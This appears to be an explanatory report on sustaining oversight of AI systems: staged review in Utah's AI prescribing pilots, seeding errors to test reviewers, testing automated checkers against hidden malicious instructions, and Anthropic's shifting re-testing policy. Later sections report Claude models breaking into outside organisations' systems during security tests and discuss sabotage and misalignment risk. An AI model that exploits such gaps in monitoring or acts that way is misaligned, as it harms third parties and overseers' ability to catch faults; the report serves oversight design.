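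ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's description of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For up to 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample of cases each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a person. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

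The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes similar stages and adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block an automated prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state and the company both describe weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample.

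If the first 100 prescriptions cause no serious problem, the rule of three shows only that such problems probably occur in fewer than 3% of cases. That record also reflects the work of the two physicians who approved each prescription. After 500 prescriptions without a serious problem, the bound falls to 0.6%, which may be good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin but not for a drug that could kill. Utah says that "the evidence we require rises with the risk", and it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far.

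The agreement requirement works like a sampling plan. If it applies to 100 cases, the AI passes when physicians disagree with it in no more than five. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would dispute 10% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing. One whose prescriptions they would dispute 4% of the time, close to what Nolla's earlier tests suggest, has about a 21% chance of failing. A larger test would distinguish these two systems much better. The state's page mentions "hundreds of cases", and with 300 the worse system would almost never pass.

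The last stage could be slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose that each month the AI treats 1,000 patients and makes a dangerous mistake with one of them. In a 12-month pilot, a 10% sample would include such a case about once every ten months. Reports of side effects might reveal the problem sooner.

The rules for restoring checks are stricter. Nolla must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, after which automated prescribing stops and physicians review every case again. The company also cannot loosen its safety protocol alone, because the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including the state's licensing division, to approve any amendment in writing.

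Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why a record from before launch is not enough reason to check less. Doctronic's data showed that its AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, a state spokesperson said in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of live use, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the live sample was small. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so they could stop the ones they disagreed with.

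The state has also tightened the requirements for Doctronic's next phase, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medications. If 250 clean renewals were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25, and its failure rate could still be as high as 11%. With 250 clean renewals in one group, the upper bound falls to about 1.2%.

Outsiders have helped supervise the pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter about the Doctronic pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, the rate of agreement with the AI came from physicians who work for Doctronic, and the company benefits if they agree. This makes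 the independent review that the state has started important.

A draft state law from November 2026 would not count the checking in Nolla's second and third stages as "meaningful review." Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a clinician would have to evaluate each output before it reached the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterward would not qualify. Systems without meaningful review could still operate under a temporary agreement with the state. The distinction is useful to any organization because a later check can reveal that a system has become worse, but too late to protect the first person it harms.

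### When an update should reset the record

A switching rule should specify which updates require a return to closer checking. AI developers have their own triggers for retesting a model, but customers can't learn from those tests how the new version will handle their work.

Resetting after every update would be safe but expensive. Suppose each update sends the agent in the running example back to full review, and it must earn every cut again with 5,000 clean readings. Even if it never makes a serious error, frequent updates will keep it from reaching the later stages:

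| Time between resets | Lowest level of review reached | Review cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 5% | $120,000 |
| Three months | 20% | $1,040,000 |
| One month | 50% | $1,800,000 |
| Half a month | 100% | $2,400,000 |

Frequent resets can also make people less safe. A company may postpone an update that fixes a security flaw because it doesn't want to lose its right to lighter checks. Reviewers who find nothing in one reset after another may start to treat resets as a formality.

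Whether a reset is worthwhile depends on how likely the update is to be bad and how much damage it could do. For the update that raised serious errors to 0.1%, half a month of full review would prevent about 32 escaped errors, assuming the company fixes the problem as soon as reviewers catch one error. That review costs $95,000 more than 5% review. At $10,000 per escaped error, the reset pays for itself only if at least 30% of updates are this bad. At $100,000 per error, 3% is enough.

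The company can therefore match the reset to the update. A new underlying model is a good reason to return to full review for any work that could cause serious harm. New permissions or a new type of task should also start with full review, but the agent can keep its record for existing work. A change to the agent's instructions might send the agent back one step, and a fix to how its messages are displayed need not affect its record.

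Testing the new version before the switch can shorten the reset. The company can run it on 1,000 past tasks, including those the old version got wrong, and compare the results. Good results would make the company more confident that the new version is no worse, so it would need less new evidence, as in the self-driving car example. Past tasks can't show how the new version handles unfamiliar work, so some extra review after the switch is still worthwhile.

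These rules work only if the company knows when the system has changed. A developer may update a model without changing the product's name, so the company's contract should require notice of updates, and its logs should record the model version behind every change. Utah's draft law would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they are running.

Twelve minor updates in a year, each too small to trigger a reset, may together leave the company with an agent that behaves very differently from the one its reviewers tested. The company should compare each new version with the version whose record justified the lighter checks, as well as with the one just before it.

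## Keeping the remaining checks effective

When a company reads only one in 20 of its agent's changes, it depends heavily on people reading that one carefully. If their catch rate falls from 60% to 25%, the company stops 1.25% of all bad changes instead of 3%, while its spending and coverage stay the same. Seeding errors is the natural first remedy, because without it, it is hard to tell whether any other remedy works.

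### What airports have learned from seeded errors

Airports have planted fake threats in security screeners' ordinary work for at least two decades. Threat Image Projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. Airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of bags. The planted images measure each screener's catch rate. They also make threats more common, which should make screeners less likely to miss them.

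*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also found more of the real items, so projected threats are useful for comparing screeners or tracking a team over time.

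But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so the catch rate for seeds can overstate the rate for real items. The study also can't show whether seeding makes people more alert, because every screener worked with seeds.

### How many seeds a company needs

A company needs far fewer seeds to measure a team than to judge one person. Suppose its agent submits 10,000 changes each month, and the company adds one seeded error for every 50. If the ten reviewers catch 60% of these 200 seeds, the team's true catch rate on such errors is probably between 53% and 67%. A fall to 50% the next month would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

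Each reviewer sees only 20 of those seeds. Buser and colleagues measured how consistently seeds rank individuals, using a reliability score from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (no measurement error). A score of 0.7 is good enough for a first impression, but a decision that affects someone's job needs at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

| Reliability | Seeds needed per screener, on average | Time at 20 seeds a month |
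|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 214 | 11 months |
| 0.9 | 481 | 2 years |

Code reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, which would change these numbers. Still, a manager who disciplines someone for missing 12 of last month's 20 seeds is probably punishing bad luck in many cases.

Seeding gets harder as a company checks fewer changes. If people read only 500 changes a month, adding 100 seeds a month would make one in six of the changes they see a fake. Ten a month would be much less conspicuous, but the company would need ten months to collect 100 results. With 25 a month, about one change in 20 would be a seed, and the company would have 100 results in four months.

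The difficulty of the seeds matters as much as their number. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A company that switches to easier seeds will therefore see its catch rate rise even if its reviewers are no more careful.

### Keeping seeds out of production

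A projected bomb exists only on the screen, and after responding, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. Anthropic's study of paid testers similarly altered only the text of the permission request.

A software company can test its reviewers by having someone outside the review team copy a real change, add a fault and put the copy's identifier on a private list. The merging tool blocks anything on that list, even if the reviewer approves it. After the reviewer decides, the tool reveals that the fault was planted and sends the original change for ordinary review. The company should first use a harmless change to check that the block works. It should also delete old faulty copies, or an engineer or agent may copy the code into real work.

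If a seed takes 20 minutes to write and 10 to read, it costs $60. At 200 seeds a month, the total is $12,000, or 6% of the cost of reviewing everything.

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item is not a projected threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A code reviewer could make the same mistake and drop a valid objection after learning that the change is real. The tool should therefore wait for the reviewer's final verdict before confirming that a change was a seed, and it should treat every objection to a real change as genuine.

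### When reviewers learn to recognize the seeds

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

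This may do less damage than it seems. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 screeners detected threats about 6.5 percentage points more often when the threats lay at an odd angle to the other items. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

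Familiarity with the test images is harder to rule out. The catch rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have remembered the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. As scores bunched together near the top, the number of seeds needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

Reviewers can recognize a planted coding error if it has no linked bug report, or if every planted error removes one line. They may then look for signs of planting instead of signs of a fault, and the measured catch rate will rise while the catch rate for real errors falls. The company can make planted errors harder to recognize by reusing errors that once escaped review and having someone check each for telltale signs before use. It can also have an outsider plant a few errors of a completely different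 kind. If reviewers catch 80% of the usual planted errors and 30% of the outsider's, they have probably learned to recognize the usual ones, unless the outsider's errors are harder to find.

A seeding program can also develop gaps. In *Aviation Security* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had incomplete seeding data for every year from 2009 to 2014. The seeding software did not work properly with some new X-ray machines, so it stayed off on those machines for an extended period. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and GAO found that TSA had no process for identifying them. TSA then began sending each region a monthly list of airports that had not reported. A software company could similarly raise an alarm in any month when a team receives no seeds.

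### Rotation and audits of approval streaks

Rotation takes reviewers off a task to rest them or to keep the task from becoming a habit. European Union rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. However, the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how performance changes over time.

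Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of an agent's work. Their data give some reason to doubt that moving reviewers between agents would help. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by about nine or ten percentage points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. The sample was small, but if the habit of approving more carries over from one agent to another, switching agents will not break it, though a few weeks of other work might. Rotation also means that some reviewers will be new to a part of the code, so they will read it more slowly and know less about what could go wrong.

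Yu and colleagues also suggest having someone recheck the work of any reviewer with a long run of approvals. The length of the run means little unless we know how often a careful reviewer would reject the agent's changes. A reviewer who normally rejects 1% of changes has only a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row, but if the agent is good enough that a careful reviewer would reject only 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

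Re-reading approved changes will find some errors, but it is a poor way to identify careless reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 60% of errors in January and 25% in July, and the share of approved changes that were bad rose from about 2.1% to 3%. An auditor who re-reads 150 approvals and catches 60% of the errors would find an average of 1.9 in January and 2.7 in July. That audit costs $3,000, and the difference is far too small to rely on. With 100 seeds, the same reviewers would catch about 60 in January and 25 in July. Streak audits are more useful for blatant cases, such as 50 approvals in ten minutes.

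### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first may find it hard to form an independent one. In a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited in Bauer's *The Institutional Window* (discussed below), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that users record their own view before they see the AI's, which also gives auditors something to examine.

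Before opening the agent's change, a code reviewer could read the bug report and list which files should change, which cases need tests and what could go wrong. A reviewer who had listed refunds would be much more likely to notice code that ignores them. The reviewer could also decide whether to approve the change before seeing the automated reviewer's comments.

Making a judgment first can leave people stubborn as well as independent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs, but they rarely revised their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from many of the AI's mistakes but also kept them from making much use of its correct answers.

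If writing the list takes three minutes, it would cost $60,000 a month for all 10,000 changes but only $3,000 for the 500 most dangerous. Reviewers may also start to resent writing the list and paste in the same one every time. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

### Asking for fewer, weightier decisions

A developer with ten minutes a day to supervise an agent could spend six seconds on each of 100 permission requests or two minutes on each of five plans. People seem to take a more active part in decisions about plans. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests.

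A user may reject a plan without having caught an error, for example because they want a different design or forgot to mention something. The rates are therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they notice dangerous ones.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A company can reduce the number of requests by automatically allowing harmless actions and blocking some dangerous ones. For example, auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so a tired user can't approve it without thinking.

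The main weakness of reviewing plans is that an agent can depart from them. A person might approve a plan to "clean up old records", and the agent might then treat every record from last year as old. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the related changes together. That works well for edits that people can undo, but before a deletion, the person needs to see the exact list of records.

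### Practice without the AI

A careful reviewer still needs the skill to recognize a fault, and a reliable agent gives people less practice. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, sets out a simple model of this problem, building on work by Singh and colleagues. Let h be the share of cases that people work through themselves, π the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from a failure, and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. People gain skill at the rate φπh and lose it at the rate γ(1 − h). To keep their skill constant, they need

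h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

As the AI improves, π falls and h rises toward 100%. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. With Bauer's values for software development (π = 0.30, φ = 0.60 and γ = 0.55), people must work through 75% of cases. In radiology, where the AI fails less often, they must work through 92%.

The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. A programmer who writes code unaided gets practice whether or not the agent would have made a mistake. Bauer also considers a version in which checking a correct answer teaches something too. Suppose it teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure. Applying both versions to software development gives very different results:

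| AI failure rate | Share needed if only failures teach | Share needed if correct work teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 59% |
| 15% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 99% | 64% |

In the second version, a better AI barely changes how much practice people need. Bauer thinks the true value is closer to the one in the first version, but calls it the parameter most worth measuring.

The other values are also rough. Bauer describes them as showing the direction and order of magnitude, not as estimates. The high rate of skill loss for software rests partly on falling employment among young developers, which is very indirect evidence of what experienced reviewers forget. The radiology value draws on the Polish colonoscopy study, which has now been corrected and whose causal interpretation other researchers dispute. The model gives organizations a good reason to schedule practice deliberately,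 but its values are too rough to be a reliable basis for deciding how much practice to schedule.

A company could start by having each reviewer spend a tenth of their time on real tasks without the agent. For ten reviewers, that adds up to one person's full-time work, which costs $20,000 a month, though the company gets some useful code in return. It could give this time to half of the reviewers for six months and then compare how many seeded errors each half catches. The practice will do little good if reviewers spend it on easy tasks or skip it whenever a deadline approaches.

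### Checking the automated checker

Automated checkers don't get tired, and Anthropic's kept a steady catch rate through long sessions, but they can still check less when told that errors are rare. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs for wrong figures. Its instructions gave the error rate, and it checked more when that rate was higher. A company that tells its automated reviewer that the coding agent has been reliable could therefore get less checking.

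Cost-cutting can weaken an automated check as well. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty briefs with one lookup per brief, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A company that cut lookups from nine to three would save money immediately but might not notice the missed errors for months.

Different checkers can miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The equivalent in code might be a missing permission check. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so combining the systems could also produce many of them.

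An AI reviewer built for a particular field can still miss most errors in it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 84% of one category of error, "general issues", planted in machine-learning papers. Two reviewers built specifically for that field found less than 3% of the errors planted in the same papers. A company that relied on either of those two would have seen few errors reported while almost all of them went undetected.

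A proper test of a checker measures both missed errors and false alarms, because a checker that flags everything would miss no errors but raise many false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both for an AI that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers examined the AI's flags on 60 randomly chosen papers by hand to see how many identified real mistakes. To estimate the share of mistakes the AI catches, they inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and ran it three times on each. Repeated runs matter because an AI may catch an error in one run and miss it in the next.

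The company should keep some test cases hidden from whoever improves the checker. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. An update can therefore make a checker better overall but worse at something a customer relies on.

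A checker's clean record deserves the same skepticism as an agent's. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models running in auto mode with hidden malicious instructions, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But with the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or fewer than one in 720. The perfect score is therefore good news about the models but almost no evidence about the checker, and it would be a serious mistake to stop testing the checker because of it.

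Finally, the company should test its automated and human review together. Suppose an automated checker flags 60% of bad changes, and people recognize 60% of the bad changes they see. If people also read every change independently, only 16% of bad changes escape. If they read only what the checker flags, 64% escape. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure the escape rate directly by planting flaws across all of their agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. It says that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags. It also proposes timing each step from the agent's action to the repair, since a flag may come too late if nobody reads it for three days.

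### Paying for checks when nothing has gone wrong

All of this costs money, and a good record makes that spending easy to cut. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that there is "always a commercial incentive" to remove the human. Companies can also hide the cost of checking, so it looks like waste when it eventually becomes visible. In Hall's example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes, and the company advertises that figure but leaves out the 11 hours someone spent verifying them.

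One way to protect the remaining checks is to base their budget on the volume of work and the harm it could do, instead of on recent incidents. Suppose the company in the running example reviews all of its 1,000 riskiest changes each month and a random 5% of the other 9,000. That costs $29,000 a month, plus the seeds. The budget doubles if the agent's output doubles, but a year without incidents doesn't change it. It falls only when the company's switching rule allows less checking.

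The argument for scaling the review budget with volume rests on arithmetic, not a trial. If the budget stays fixed while volume doubles, either the share of changes reviewed or the time for each review falls by half, even if nobody decides to check less. But a product team can still shrink a budget that scales by labeling risky changes as safe, so someone outside the team should audit the labels. A protected budget also doesn't ensure that reviewers read carefully, so part of it should pay for planting known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

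Organizations can also fund the safety function separately from the product, so that a product manager cannot cut reviewers to pay for new features. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. The contrast between Naval Reactors and NASA's Shuttle program fits this advice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who controlled the money.

GAO's audit gives more direct evidence that it matters who runs the tests. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of those airports, so the local results had probably overstated their performance. Local staff need not have been dishonest, since officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognize. The gap narrowed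 over another six months of outside testing, and TSA credited better communication with local managers. The agency then planned to replace the contractor with a team from its own headquarters, which would be independent of the airports but not of TSA.

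## Re-testing AI models that are already in use

A company can plant errors in its own agent's work, but it can't easily find out whether the underlying model would help someone build a biological weapon or quietly sabotage a project, so it depends on the model's developer to test for these. Developers run such tests before release, but the results can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because users find better ways to prompt it, companies connect it to new tools, and testers come up with harder tests.

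A developer can test again when it builds a more capable successor, trains the existing model further, permits a new use, learns of an incident, or reaches a scheduled date. Scheduled testing has the advantage that nobody has to notice a change or an incident first. If a policy requires new tests only when a model has become significantly more capable, someone has to judge how capable it is before running the tests that would show it.

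### How Anthropic moved from triggers to a calendar

Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment for dangerous abilities if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Otherwise, "no further testing" was necessary, although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

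In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had finished a round of tests three days late and said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Full assessments therefore became less frequent for a reason unrelated to the models' record. The change may have made each assessment better, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

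The compute trigger was useful because it required testing sooner when progress sped up. If a developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit applies first. If growth accelerates to 81-fold a year, it quadruples in less than four months, and the compute trigger applies first.

Anthropic replaced both conditions in February 2026, when version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, requires a report every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automating research. For each of these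 models, Anthropic must present test results and other evidence, describe its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can group similar models, and the policy doesn't require the tests to be new.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. These rules partly replace the old compute trigger, but they rely on Anthropic's judgment instead of a numerical threshold.

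Since version 3.4, a report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic says makes it easier to be thorough. A model released the day after the coverage date could therefore wait about seven months to appear in a Risk Report, though a significantly more capable one would need its own analysis at release. Version 3.4 also reduced the group guaranteed access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

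### What the new policy dropped

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new policies. The largest change is that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks at an acceptable level. It also dropped the predefined tiers of stronger safeguards for future models, the requirement to write an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and references to nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations. The existing safeguards stayed in place.

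Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer support a claim that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Slower studies, such as a laboratory trial, take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. The company also found that one developer might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, and that governments were prioritizing competitiveness.

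None of these reasons is that earlier models had proved safe. Anthropic relaxed its promises because it expected to fall behind less careful rivals, the competitive pressure that Barkett and colleagues describe. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. They were critical of the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

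Outside review could address that objection, but the policy seldom requires it. Anthropic must obtain it only if a report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or contributes enough to research to plausibly double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

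### Three developers' rules compared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison uses version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). It also uses an old version (2.2) of Anthropic's policy, so there may be newer versions of the other two as well.

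| Reason to test or assess again | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Separate risk analysis if "significantly more capable" | Tests for every new frontier model it plans to release | Assessment before a new frontier model's first release |
| More training of an existing model | Covered in the next Risk Report | If an update brings an unexpectedly large gain | If a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better |
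| A set interval | Risk Report every three to six months | None | Regular tests, with no fixed number of months |
| A new use | If an internal model does large-scale autonomous research | If new conditions, such as releasing the model's weights, undermine the old assessment | Large-scale internal use can require a review |
| Outside review | Required in narrow cases | Left to the company | Left to the company |

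Only Anthropic has a fixed deadline, with a report due every six months. This matters most for small updates that add up, because a rule that depends on someone noticing a large gain may never apply to them. A regular report at least requires the developer to examine the model it is now selling.

All three companies began with numerical triggers for re-testing. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The later versions leave more to judgment. Judgment can be better than a poorly chosen number, since effective compute is hard to measure and doesn't closely match danger. But outsiders can check much more easily whether a company has kept to a number.

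The policies also differ in how they account for competitors. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay its models in the meantime.

### Were the reports on time, and did they contain new tests?

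Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and its second on August 14, ten days before the six-month limit. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the second report's coverage date was July 15, the full 30 days before publication that the policy allows, so it left out the model Opus 5, which came out after that date. Between the two reports, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

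The August report combined old evidence with new test results for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that only about one of the roughly 60 pages in the misalignment chapter covers models other than Model 2 and Mythos 5, the strongest released model at the time. This focus makes sense if danger grows with ability, because evidence that a stronger model can't cause a catastrophe usually applies to a weaker one too. It makes less sense for problems with a model's goals, since an older model can have a fault that its successor lacks.

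In that chapter, Anthropic cites both its track record with earlier models and an assessment of the new ones to support its claim that the new models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier pilot report in which Anthropic went further, arguing that its assessment of two models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Under that argument, a result can carry over to a model that did not exist at the time of testing. That depends on who decides whether the new model is within the scope.

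Outside reviewers also count a clean record as evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage important work, and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Weeks of use by many people are good evidence about faults that users would notice, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, which succeeds only if nobody notices it.

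Repeating the old tests, even every week, would have revealed little about whether Anthropic's models can automate research. The company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that the models did so well that the scores no longer distinguished between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk but with noticeably less conviction.

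METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Techkoll's AI-written article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

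The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out, so METR's work went beyond what the policy required. The reviews varied greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. Someone who hears that an outside group reviewed a model should ask what the group could see and who could stop it from publishing.

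### Incidents that routine checks had missed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic did not find these cases through a scheduled re-test. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident then known dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar's office is a critic of Anthropic, but the timing partly supports its criticism.

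The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

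Until July, Anthropic had no recorded incidents of this kind because nobody had looked in the right place. The wider search is much better evidence, but it could also miss incidents, partly because Claude reviewed the transcripts of Claude models and could share a blind spot with them. The search found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to measure what share of incidents it catches.

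For 11 months, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. The filters were already off when Anthropic published its February report, which had not considered these platforms. The company later raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

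In both cases, failure increased scrutiny. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Yet Anthropic's policy doesn't list an incident among the events that require a risk analysis outside the normal schedule. A developer or customer could easily add that rule and extend it to competitors' incidents, since a competitor's incident prompted the search here.

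### How much time and money testing gets
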